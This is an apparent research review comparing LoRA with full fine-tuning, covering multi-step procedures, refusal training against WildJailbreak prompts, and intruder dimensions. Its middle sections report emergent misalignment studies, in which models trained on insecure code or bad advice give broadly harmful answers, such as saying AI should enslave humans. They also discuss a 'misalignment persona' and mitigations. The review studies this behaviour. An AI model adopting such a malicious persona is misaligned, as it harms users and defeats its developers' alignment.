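Overfitting may be a simpler explanation for the travel results. Dennis and colleagues trained for 20 passes with both methods, but they report selecting the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss only for full fine-tuning. If they graded the final LoRA adapter, it had trained for 17 passes beyond its best loss. Its average loss rose by 0.05 between the third pass and the sixth, and at that pace it would have exceeded the loss from full fine-tuning by about the eighth. The low loss and the poor behavior might then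 come from different checkpoints. Overfitting could also explain why rank 128 did worst, since a larger adapter can memorize more. Grading the LoRA model from the third pass would show whether this explanation is right.

Another problem is that the team set alpha to twice the rank, so the multiplier on BA stayed at 2 instead of shrinking as the rank rose. At rank 128, the early updates would be about eight times as large as at rank 16. The falling scores on travel booking may reflect these larger updates rather than anything about procedures, though on insurance claims rank 128 did slightly better than rank 32.

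Dennis and colleagues tried only one learning rate for LoRA, 0.0002, which is a fifth of the best rate that O'Neill and colleagues found. The low rate is less of a concern because the multiplier at rank 64 was four times as large as O'Neill's, so the early updates were about the same size. Dennis and colleagues argue that no other rate would have helped, because LoRA had already converged and begun to overfit. This shows that the rate was high enough to reduce the loss, but not that a lower rate or a shorter run would have led to the same behavior.

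It would also help to know how the models scored before training. On travel booking, LoRA at rank 32 scored 2.27 for accuracy about what the customer had said and 2.00 for consistency. An ordinary chat model can presumably remember where a customer wants to go, so scores this low seem more likely to reflect damage from training than a failure to learn.

The domains are hard to compare because the travel model was smaller and from an older generation than the others, and the amount of data varied. There were about 104 conversations per route for Zoom support, 22 for travel booking and 1.1 for insurance claims. By Claude's grades, LoRA's deficit grows in the same order, so having few conversations per route could explain the pattern as well as the number of steps does. Even so, full fine-tuning scored 4.47 on insurance with about one conversation per route, which would be an important advantage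 if the result holds up.

### Whether the loss sweeps disagree

These results do not necessarily contradict the near-parity that O'Neill and colleagues found with similar models and ranks, because the two teams mostly measured different things. O'Neill and colleagues mainly compared the methods by loss. When they graded behavior, each model wrote only the last reply of a conversation whose earlier turns were already correct.

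In a full conversation, small differences add up. Suppose that a model trained with full fine-tuning makes each decision correctly 97% of the time and a LoRA model 94%, and that mistakes are independent:

| Decisions in the conversation | Full fine-tuning gets all of them right | LoRA gets all of them right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 94% |
| 5 | 86% | 73% |
| 10 | 74% | 54% |

A difference that is hard to see in a single reply grows to 20 points after ten decisions. LoRA and full fine-tuning could therefore have nearly the same loss but differ greatly in how well they follow procedures.

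The losses conflict, though. LoRA never had the lower loss in the matched comparisons by O'Neill and colleagues, but on travel booking its loss was 0.08 nats lower than full fine-tuning's when each method was measured at its best checkpoint. A gap that large in the opposite direction suggests that the training setups differed in some important way. One difference is that O'Neill and colleagues trained for a single pass.

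### A second task with many steps

*TimeWarp* (2026) provides some independent support for the finding about procedures. It tests whether models can complete tasks on websites that imitate designs from different years, such as looking up facts or ordering clothes that meet certain conditions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on demonstrations by GPT-5, in which every step includes reasoning, a plan, notes to remember and an action.

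With full fine-tuning, the model completed 38.5% of the tasks after three passes. Models with LoRA adapters of rank 4, 8 and 16 did far worse. They took fewer steps, partly because they tended to stop early with a wrong answer. Some of the travel agents similarly reached an ending through the wrong steps.

The researchers tried several training lengths for LoRA, so training for too many passes is a less likely explanation here. But they didn't test ranks above 16, and a larger adapter might have done better.

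### Small adapters trained on written skills

Other work suggests that models can learn procedures through small adapters. Zhang and Qi (2026), in *Skill-to-LoRA*, studied "skills", which are files of written instructions that tell a coding agent how to do one kind of job. An agent normally has to reread the whole file at every step. Zhang and Qi gave a model each file, had it write example requests and answers, and trained a separate adapter for each skill on those examples. The agent, Qwen3.6-27B, then used the adapter instead of the file.

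On 210 software tasks covering 21 skills, the agent solved 65 with the adapters, 54 with the files and 59 with neither. The six-task difference between using the adapters and using neither could easily be chance. In a test of wrong adapters, the agent solved 46.7% of tasks with the right adapter and 35.6% with the one for the least similar skill. The wrong adapter still did much better than no adapter, so part of the benefit had little to do with the particular procedure.

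Zhang and Qi also varied the number of examples and the rank for one skill, which concerns automated software builds. The number of weight updates follows from their settings of one pass and 16 examples per update:

| Examples | Rank | Weight updates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 88.2 |
| 32 | 16 | 2 | 86.7 |
| 64 | 8 | 4 | 93.2 |
| 64 | 16 | 4 | 93.5 |
| 64 | 32 | 4 | 93.5 |
| 128 | 16 | 8 | 88.2 |

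Training on 64 examples gave the best score, and rank made almost no difference. But four updates are too few for any of these adapters to come near its capacity, so we can't conclude much from the experiment about whether a hard procedure needs a high rank. It seems unlikely that 128 examples are really worse than 64, so differences of about 5 points may be noise.

Zhang and Qi also did not compare the method with full fine-tuning. At most, their results suggest that a tiny adjustment can help a large model that can already do the work. They expect the method to suit stable workflows best and to lose rare cases. A branching procedure has many rare cases, since most customers never reach most of its branches.

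### Classifying unsafe prompts

The most careful comparison tests a much simpler behavior, labeling a prompt as safe or unsafe. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained models with 400 million parameters to do this, using 29,095 examples. Their main test used an encoder, a kind of model that reads the whole prompt and outputs a label instead of writing text. They trained it 15 times with each method, using different random seeds, and decided beforehand to call the methods equivalent if the difference was clearly within 2 points.

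They began with common default learning rates, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. They then tried six rates for each method on separate validation data and repeated the test with the best ones, which were a quarter of the defaults in both cases. The scores below are averages of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe ones:

| Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
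|---|---|---|
| Default | 82.57% | 84.63% |
| Tuned | 84.45% | 84.07% |

Tuning the learning rate removed full fine-tuning's lead, and the two methods then passed the test for equivalence. LoRA was far more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. On the validation data, LoRA scored 86.9% at its best rate, 83.6% at its default and 68.0% at five times its default, while full fine-tuning scored 83.2% at five times its own default.

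Dennis and colleagues used these same default learning rates, but Alderete and colleagues multiplied BA by 16 instead of 2, which made their updates much larger at the same rate. Even after tuning, their early updates were about twice the size of those in the rank-16 travel run. Both methods need tuning on procedures too, but the specific learning-rate change that Alderete and colleagues made doesn't carry over, and their results don't show that tuning would improve LoRA there.

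The content of the training examples also affected the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. At the default rates, full fine-tuning led by 2.65 points when a similar model that generates text learned to write only a verdict. When the model learned to write the verdict and then a one-sentence reason, LoRA scored 82.7% and full fine-tuning 82.6%. Because the reason came after the verdict, it could help only through training. Replacing the reasons with one fixed sentence of similar length removed the whole benefit, while using reasons written for other prompts with the same verdict kept 60% of it.

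The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because halving LoRA's learning rate also raised the verdict-only score by 1.67 points. Still, a company training its assistant with LoRA might try adding a short explanation of why the assistant needs the order number.

### Refusing harmful requests

Refusal is closer to the order-number rule, because the model has to write a reply but makes its main decision at the start. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three models on 4,000 refusals of harmful requests. They then measured how often disguised harmful requests from a test called WildJailbreak still succeeded:

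| Model | Before training | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning with ordinary examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05% | 7.80% | 0.05% | 16.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30% | 0.45% | 0.05% | 15.30% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70% | 7.15% | 0.00% | 29.35% |

Full fine-tuning on refusals alone appeared to give the best defense, but the models also refused many harmless requests because they hadn't learned when to refuse. Adding 12,000 ordinary examples reduced the side effects but also weakened the defense. LoRA balanced the two better in all three models without the extra data, and changing its rank made little difference.

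With DPO, however, which trains on preferred and rejected responses, LoRA changed the models less than full fine-tuning did on the same refusal data. For Qwen2.5-7B, 29.40% of the disguised requests still succeeded after LoRA and 15.95% after full fine-tuning. LoRA's performance therefore depends on the training method as well as the behavior.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, to refuse openly harmful questions. The models had 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. A rank-1 adapter on the MLP layers made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did. They plotted every checkpoint from both methods, so the result does not depend on choosing a good point to stop training.

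In the 14-billion-parameter model, higher LoRA ranks did not improve the balance between safety and reasoning, and adapting only the middle third of the layers was often enough. Full fine-tuning changed the same model in dozens of directions per matrix, so a method can make a more complicated change than the task requires.

LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and other abilities in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute this to the kind of ability the model had to keep, since following instructions may involve fewer directions in the weights than reasoning does. But this model was also less than a quarter of the size of the smallest reasoning model, and their experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of the kind of ability.

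*Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained to decide what outside information, if any, to retrieve before answering a question about a picture. The model made this choice about equally well whether it was trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

### Which rules seem to need full fine-tuning

LoRA and full fine-tuning differed most clearly on long tasks in which every step depends on the model's earlier ones. Full fine-tuning did better at booking travel, handling claims and using websites. With supervised training and a suitable learning rate, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning on tasks that require a single decision, such as labeling a prompt, refusing a request or choosing what to look up.

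The number of branches is a weaker guide to LoRA's deficit. Travel booking and Zoom support each have 14 steps and three decision points, but with either judge, the deficit was more than twice as large for travel booking as for Zoom support. Model size, the amount of data or the subject must account for some of that difference.

It is also unclear whether long procedures really need a high rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman proved a relevant result for a simplified linear model. If the change that a task requires is spread over about d directions, an adapter of rank r leaves an error of at least

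$$L \ge C\left(1 - \frac{r}{d}\right)$$

whenever r is less than d, where C is the error from predicting zero every time. An adapter of rank 1 is enough if refusal takes about one direction. If a procedure took 1,000, an adapter of rank 128 would leave at least 87% of the error. But in that case LoRA should have had a higher loss than full fine-tuning on travel booking, and it had a lower one. Either the loss missed the part of the task that required a high rank, or something other than rank caused the failure.

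The order-number rule involves a single decision near the start of a conversation, so LoRA is a reasonable first choice. The eight-rule refund procedure in *trajectory-judge* is closer to Zoom support, so the company should test both the LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions of its assistant in complete conversations before choosing one for that procedure. No experiment has yet varied the number of branches while keeping the model, the subject and the number of conversations per route the same.

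## How far a trained behavior spreads under each method

Training an assistant to ask for order numbers when handling refunds may also change how it behaves in unrelated conversations. Ye and colleagues found thousands of small, ordinary-looking datasets with such side effects. Most research on how far a behavior spreads uses harmful training data, because the resulting behavior is easy to distinguish from the original model's and count.

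In the most direct comparison so far, LoRA spread a harmful behavior further than full fine-tuning did. The size of the difference is uncertain, and the training data seems to matter more than the fine-tuning method.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws but never mentioned them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to coding, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user's request called for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues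 call the effect emergent misalignment, and suspect that it depends on the intent the examples imply and not just on their content.

### Model size

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. According to a summary by Betley and colleagues, up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the rate rose with model size except in Gemma. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. In OpenAI's models, Betley and colleagues found higher rates in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

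Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) covered a wider range of model sizes in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They used rank-32 LoRA to train each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Another model scored each version's answers for alignment from 0 to 10. The table gives the average gap in scores between the secure and insecure versions for the eleven open models they trained twice. A larger gap means more emergent misalignment.

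| Model | Parameters | Average gap | Runs with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.7 | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.8 | 1 of 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.1 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.2 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 1.5 | 1 of 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.0 | 0 of 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.7 | 1 of 2 |
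| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | 0.3 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.0 | 0 of 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 0.2 | 0 of 2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | 0.0 | 0 of 2 |

Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the gap when they included GPT-4o and another 8-billion-parameter model. The correlation was 0.90 when they trained on reckless medical advice instead of code. But models of the same size differed a lot, and they acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o could be responsible for the correlation for code.

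Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the effect appears reliably only above about 200 billion parameters. That can't be a general threshold, since Betley and colleagues found the effect in a 32-billion-parameter model. Training length may explain some of the difference, because Schreiber and Goldstein's models received only 43 weight updates, each based on 128 examples.

The evidence below 200 billion parameters is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues (2025) in which, after medical training, about 42% of answers from Qwen3-32B were misaligned, compared with at most 9% from the 8-billion-parameter version. They also cite a study by Dickson and colleagues (2025) in which larger models between 1 and 32 billion parameters were less misaligned, though the trend was not statistically significant. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on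 the questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

### The same insecure code with both methods

Full fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment. In an appendix to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B after training on openly harmful text. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) asked whether it also happens with insecure code, where the examples don't openly express harm.

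They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure examples from Betley and colleagues, using either rank-32 LoRA on all linear layers or full fine-tuning. Both methods used the same prompt format and made 750 updates with 8 examples each. Each model then gave 100 answers to each of eight questions unrelated to code. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it was harmful and reasonably coherent. These are the results for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B:

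| Run | LoRA, insecure code | LoRA, secure code | Full fine-tuning, insecure code | Full fine-tuning, secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75% | 0.25% | 0.12% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 5.12% | 0.12% | 0.62% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 5.50% | 0.00% | 0.75% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 2.88% | 0.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 4 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Drake and Eberstadt pool runs 1 to 4 and get 3.4% for LoRA and 0.3% for full fine-tuning. The pretrained version of the model showed the same pattern at lower rates, 1.8% and 0.1%. LoRA had no visible effect in run 4, so the outcome partly depends on the random seed. Judging errors also matter more at rates this low. One of the researchers rated 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 176.

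The main runs used a learning rate of 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. In a check with the same software and a rate of 0.00002 for both, LoRA misaligned 3.5% of answers and full fine-tuning 0.1%. That rules out the difference in rates as the cause, but it doesn't show that the rate suited full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt also tried other rates:

| Learning rate, full fine-tuning | Final training loss | Misaligned answers, of 800 | Coherent prose answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose |
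|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.159 | 6 | 196 | 3.1% |
| 0.00001 | 0.178 | 7 | 429 | 1.6% |
| 0.00002 (main runs) | 0.202 | 1 | 87 | 1.1% |
| 0.00005 | 0.277 | 0 | 7 | 0.0% |

Training loss was lowest at the lowest learning rate, so the main runs probably used too high a rate for full fine-tuning. At that lowest rate, six answers were misaligned, compared with two after training on secure code, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

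### Answers written as code

The table also shows a problem with the headline comparison. After full fine-tuning at the main rate, the model answered most of the eight questions with code, although none was about programming. The headline percentages count these answers as not misaligned, even though a model that replies with code has little chance to say anything misaligned.

For runs 0 to 2, Drake and Eberstadt also report rates among coherent prose answers. Pooling these runs gives a much smaller gap:

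| Runs 0 to 2 | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned share of all answers | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Misaligned share of coherent prose | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The gap falls from tenfold to twofold, though the 3.4% comes from only 12 misaligned answers. Other results suggest the true gap is somewhat larger. With full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, the model still wrote prose about half the time, and 1.6% of its prose answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt also fully fine-tuned a coding version of Qwen2.5-32B, then prompted it to reason step by step, which made it answer in prose about 90% of the time. Only 4 of its 243 coherent prose answers were misaligned. Full fine-tuning therefore probably spreads misalignment less than LoRA in this setting, but by a factor of perhaps two to four.

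### A persona as a shortcut

Drake and Eberstadt explain the difference in terms of a "misalignment persona", a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. When they added this direction to the activations of a model that had never trained on insecure code, 2.8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction.

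A model can learn to write insecure code through a change that affects only coding, or by shifting toward a generally malicious persona, which also makes many other harmful responses more likely. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the broad shift is an easy way to lower the loss when the training method has limited capacity, because the persona already exists in the model. Full fine-tuning gives the model enough freedom to learn the coding task directly, so it doesn't need the broad shift.

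They tested this by shifting the original model's activations along the persona direction and measuring the loss on insecure code. Shifting toward the persona lowered the loss slightly or left it unchanged, while shifting away raised it. The slope of the loss against the shift was −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning, the slope was −0.004, as the account predicts.

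The slope on secure code was −0.37, about 70% as steep as on insecure code. Most of the benefit therefore can't come from making the model more willing to write insecure code. The direction may also capture something that helps with both datasets, such as their format.

Drake and Eberstadt use "capacity" loosely, to mean a combination of rank and how far training has progressed. The word also can't mean storage here, because the dataset is too small to fill the adapter. Each training example has at most 1,024 tokens, so at one bit per token the whole dataset contains no more than about 6 million bits. A rank-32 adapter on all the linear layers of this model has about 270 million parameters and could hold about 540 million bits.

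### Adapter rank and training progress

If limited capacity causes the spread, higher ranks should reduce it. In single runs at a learning rate of 0.00001, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt then tried ranks 1 and 64 at two other learning rates. Ordering the six runs by final training loss gives this table:

| Rank | Learning rate | Final training loss | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose |
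|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000003 | 0.254 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.198 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.179 | 3.8% | 19.6% |
| 64 | 0.000003 | 0.155 | 5.1% | 8.1% |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.145 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 0.00003 | 0.142 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

As the loss falls, the share of prose answers that are misaligned rises and then declines. Training progress could explain this pattern without any separate effect of rank. A model may first pick up a broad tendency and then narrow it as it fits the examples more closely. Drake and Eberstadt predicted that rank 1 would cause more misalignment than rank 64 at every learning rate, but the prediction failed at the lowest rate, where the rank-1 adapter learned almost nothing.

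Training progress doesn't explain why full fine-tuning produced fewer misaligned answers, though. At a loss of 0.159, 3.1% of its prose answers were misaligned, compared with 8.1% for the rank-64 adapter at a loss of 0.155. At a loss of about 0.20, the shares were 1.1% for full fine-tuning and 15.8% for the rank-1 adapter. These are single runs with few misaligned answers, but they suggest that the methods differ in how far the behavior spreads, even when they fit the training data about equally well.

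The results at smaller sizes also fit the capacity account poorly. With the same ranks and learning rate, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. An adapter of a given rank has fewer parameters in a smaller model, so if capacity alone mattered, misalignment should have spread more in these models. Drake and Eberstadt reply that the persona isn't a useful shortcut in the 7-billion-parameter model, where shifting toward it barely changes the loss on insecure code.

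Researchers also disagree about whether stopping training early prevents the spread. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding task by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant misalignment. Stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task in five of the seven affected runs, but never with medical advice. Betley and colleagues were more doubtful, because performance on the coding task kept improving as misalignment grew. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes a search over learning schedules that found no clear way to get better-aligned models at the same or lower training loss.

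### The direction of the activation shift

Drake and Eberstadt also measured whether training moved the model's activations toward the persona. They report the cosine between the shift and the persona direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The first column below uses the answers from which they had derived the direction, and the second uses 200 ordinary answers from the original model:

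| Training on insecure code | Original answers | Independent answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the original answers, LoRA shifts the model toward the persona and full fine-tuning shifts it away. On the independent answers, both methods shift it away, so whether they shift it in opposite directions depends on the test set. The methods rank in the same order on both sets, with full fine-tuning lowest.

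Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the activations away from the persona nearly as much as insecure code did. This movement therefore seems to be a general effect of full fine-tuning on this kind of data, not a sign that the model had found a narrow way to write insecure code. The persona direction comes from LoRA-trained models, which could favor LoRA in this comparison.

### Inoculation

Inoculation changes the training prompts so that the unwanted behavior looks appropriate. Drake and Eberstadt added text describing the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested, then left it out during testing. Misaligned answers under LoRA fell from about 5% to zero in all three runs of 800 answers each. The shift toward the persona also nearly disappeared.

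This fits their account, because examples that describe a helpful assistant following instructions are less likely to teach a model a malicious persona. But inoculation also reduced the share of insecure code from 28% to 10% when the extra text was absent, compared with 14% for models fully fine-tuned on secure code. The model may have learned to write insecure code only when the prompt calls for it, which would leave little insecure behavior to spread. The result supports the idea that implied intent matters, but it provides no evidence about capacity.

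Drake and Eberstadt targeted the persona more directly by removing the persona direction from the activations throughout LoRA training and restoring it for testing. This reduced misaligned answers to between 0.8% and 1.6% in three runs, compared with 4.4% to 6.0% when they removed a random direction. In the run they report in detail, the model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% with the random direction. This is better evidence that the persona contributes to the spread, since most of the narrow behavior remained.

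### Openly harmful advice

Full fine-tuning did not contain the effect of bad medical advice. Using about 7,000 examples and a single run for each combination, Drake and Eberstadt found these rates in the instruction-tuned model:

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.75% | 0.12% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.25% | 1.00% |

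They suggest that openly harmful advice is already close to general misalignment, so a model that learns it directly becomes broadly misaligned even without a shortcut. Insecure code is further away, so full fine-tuning may learn it separately. This explanation is still mostly a hypothesis, because their geometric measure of distance barely distinguishes the two datasets. How harmful the examples look is a poor substitute for that measure. The sports advice had the highest harm rating of their datasets, but under full fine-tuning it led to misaligned answers only 6.4% of the time, compared with 13.9% for financial advice and 21.7% for medical advice (averages for the pretrained and instruction-tuned models).

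Suppressing the persona can increase misalignment with this kind of data. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed the activations away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from 19% to 28%, averaged over three runs. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 24% to 50%. The model seems to have compensated for the push by learning a stronger version of the persona.

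All of these experiments use Qwen2.5 models. In a single LoRA run on Gemma-2-27B, the model learned to write more insecure code, but only 1.7% of its other answers were misaligned, compared with 0.5% after training on secure code. LoRA may therefore spread the behavior further only in certain models.

### Whether the data matter more than the method

In Drake and Eberstadt's results, replacing insecure code with bad medical advice raises misalignment by 20 points under LoRA and 22 under full fine-tuning. Switching between the two methods changes misalignment by 5 points for code and 3 for medical advice. The training data have the larger effect, although whether insecure code has a noticeable effect at all may depend on the method.

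Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found a similar pattern in a different comparison. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the student, to imitate a misaligned copy, the teacher, using harmless material. The student learned in one of three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.
- Off-policy distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in those answers.
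- On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token.

They used either varied everyday requests or math problems as prompts. Before training, 6.7% of the student's answers were misaligned. Afterward, the rates were:

| Training method | Everyday requests | Math problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% | 32.0 points |
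| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% | 42.7 points |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% | 39.7 points |

Changing the prompts moved the rate by 32 to 43 points, while changing the method moved it by at most 14. Askin and colleagues trained all of these models with LoRA, so the results don't show whether data also matters more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

In separate experiments, Askin and colleagues trained models directly on misaligned examples and found that the kind of request affected the spread more than its subject did. Bad medical advice, for example, spread more readily to financial advice than to summaries of medical texts. If harmless rules behave similarly, the order-number rule might carry over more easily to conversations about repairs or subscriptions than to a request to summarize the refund policy. A company could check this by testing the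 assistant on other kinds of customer conversations, including ones where asking for an order number makes no sense.

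## What the weight changes look like

Researchers can also compare LoRA and full fine-tuning by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and studying the difference, ΔW. With LoRA, ΔW is the scaled product of B and A, so its rank can't exceed the rank of the adapter. Full fine-tuning has no such limit, so its ΔW might have low or high rank. If full fine-tuning on a long procedure produces a high-rank ΔW, that could explain why LoRA did so badly at booking travel and handling insurance claims.

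### Splitting a matrix into directions

The main tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece picks out one direction in the input and turns it into one direction in the output. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece depends only on the sum of the two input numbers, and the second only on their difference. An input of (1, 1) comes out as (4, 4), four times as long, and (1, −1) comes out as (2, −2), twice as long. These factors, 4 and 2, are the singular values, and they measure how strong each piece is.

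The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries, here 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. It also equals the sum of the squared singular values, here 16 + 4. The first piece, which has rank 1, therefore captures 80% of the squared norm. No other rank-1 matrix is closer to the original. In general, the r pieces with the largest singular values add up to the closest matrix of rank r.

Effective rank estimates how many directions a matrix really uses, counting weak ones for less. If p<sub>i</sub> is each singular value divided by their total, the usual definition is

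$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

In the example, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, which gives 1.89. Two equally strong directions would give 2, and a single direction would give 1.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, applied SVD to whole weight matrices before and after training. They compared each of the ten strongest directions in each trained matrix with every direction in the original, using cosine similarity. If a direction's highest similarity was below a threshold such as 0.5, they called it an intruder dimension.

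Suppose the two strongest directions in a weight matrix have singular values of 10 and 8. If LoRA puts its whole change into one unrelated direction with a singular value of 12, that direction becomes the strongest in the matrix. Full fine-tuning could make a change with the same squared norm by spreading it over 400 directions with singular values of 0.6, all far weaker than the original two.

The measurements are consistent with this account. Shuttleworth and colleagues studied RoBERTa-base, a small model trained on six classification tasks, and LLaMA2-7B, trained on math or code. LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to at least 256 in LLaMA2-7B. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their ten strongest directions. The difference is less clear among weaker directions, where full fine-tuning on code produced about as many intruders as LoRA did.

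*VeFA* (2025) objects that cosines between old and new directions can fall when training only changes their order, which doesn't necessarily mean the model has forgotten anything. Reordering alone can't create an intruder, because the test uses each new direction's best match among all the original ones. But mixing original directions can create one. An equal mixture of five has a cosine of only 0.45 with each, so an intruder isn't necessarily entirely new to the matrix.

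In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) use each matrix's original singular values to calculate how strong an update must be to create an intruder. An intruder should appear when the strongest direction in the scaled BA exceeds this threshold. The calculated threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of cases. Full fine-tuning spread its change over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the strongest new direction was 100 to 200 times below the threshold.

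How often LoRA crosses the threshold depends heavily on the model and the settings. With rank-256 adapters, 91% of the matrices in Mistral-7B had intruders, compared with 8% to 17% in Qwen and Llama and none in OLMo-2. Halving the learning rate cut Mistral's share to 27% without lowering its score on math problems. Xie and Alanwar found more intruders at higher ranks, while Shuttleworth and colleagues found fewer. The results probably differ because Xie and Alanwar kept the learning rate fixed, whereas Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered it as they raised the rank in RoBERTa.

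### Turning the intruders down

Models with more intruders also forgot more, but both could simply result from heavier training. To test for a causal link, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of the top intruder in each matrix after training:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma u v^T$$

Here W<sub>0</sub> is the original matrix, σ is the intruder's singular value, and u and v are its output and input directions. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on text like that used in pretraining. These are the percentage changes for LLaMA2-7B:

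| Training data | LoRA rank | Task accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Task accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Math | 64 | +0.3% | −14.2% | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| Math | 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Code | 16 | −0.1% | −13.2% | −1.6% | −37.5% |
| Code | 64 | +0.3% | −4.3% | −5.0% | −12.7% |
| Code | 256 | −0.9% | −7.0% | −4.3% | −12.8% |

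Slightly reducing the intruder dimensions removed some of the forgetting with little loss of task accuracy. The best-known result, a third less forgetting with 0.1% lower accuracy, is the most favorable case in the table. At rank 16 on math, the same reduction lowered accuracy by 15%, so the intruder dimensions also contribute to the new skill.

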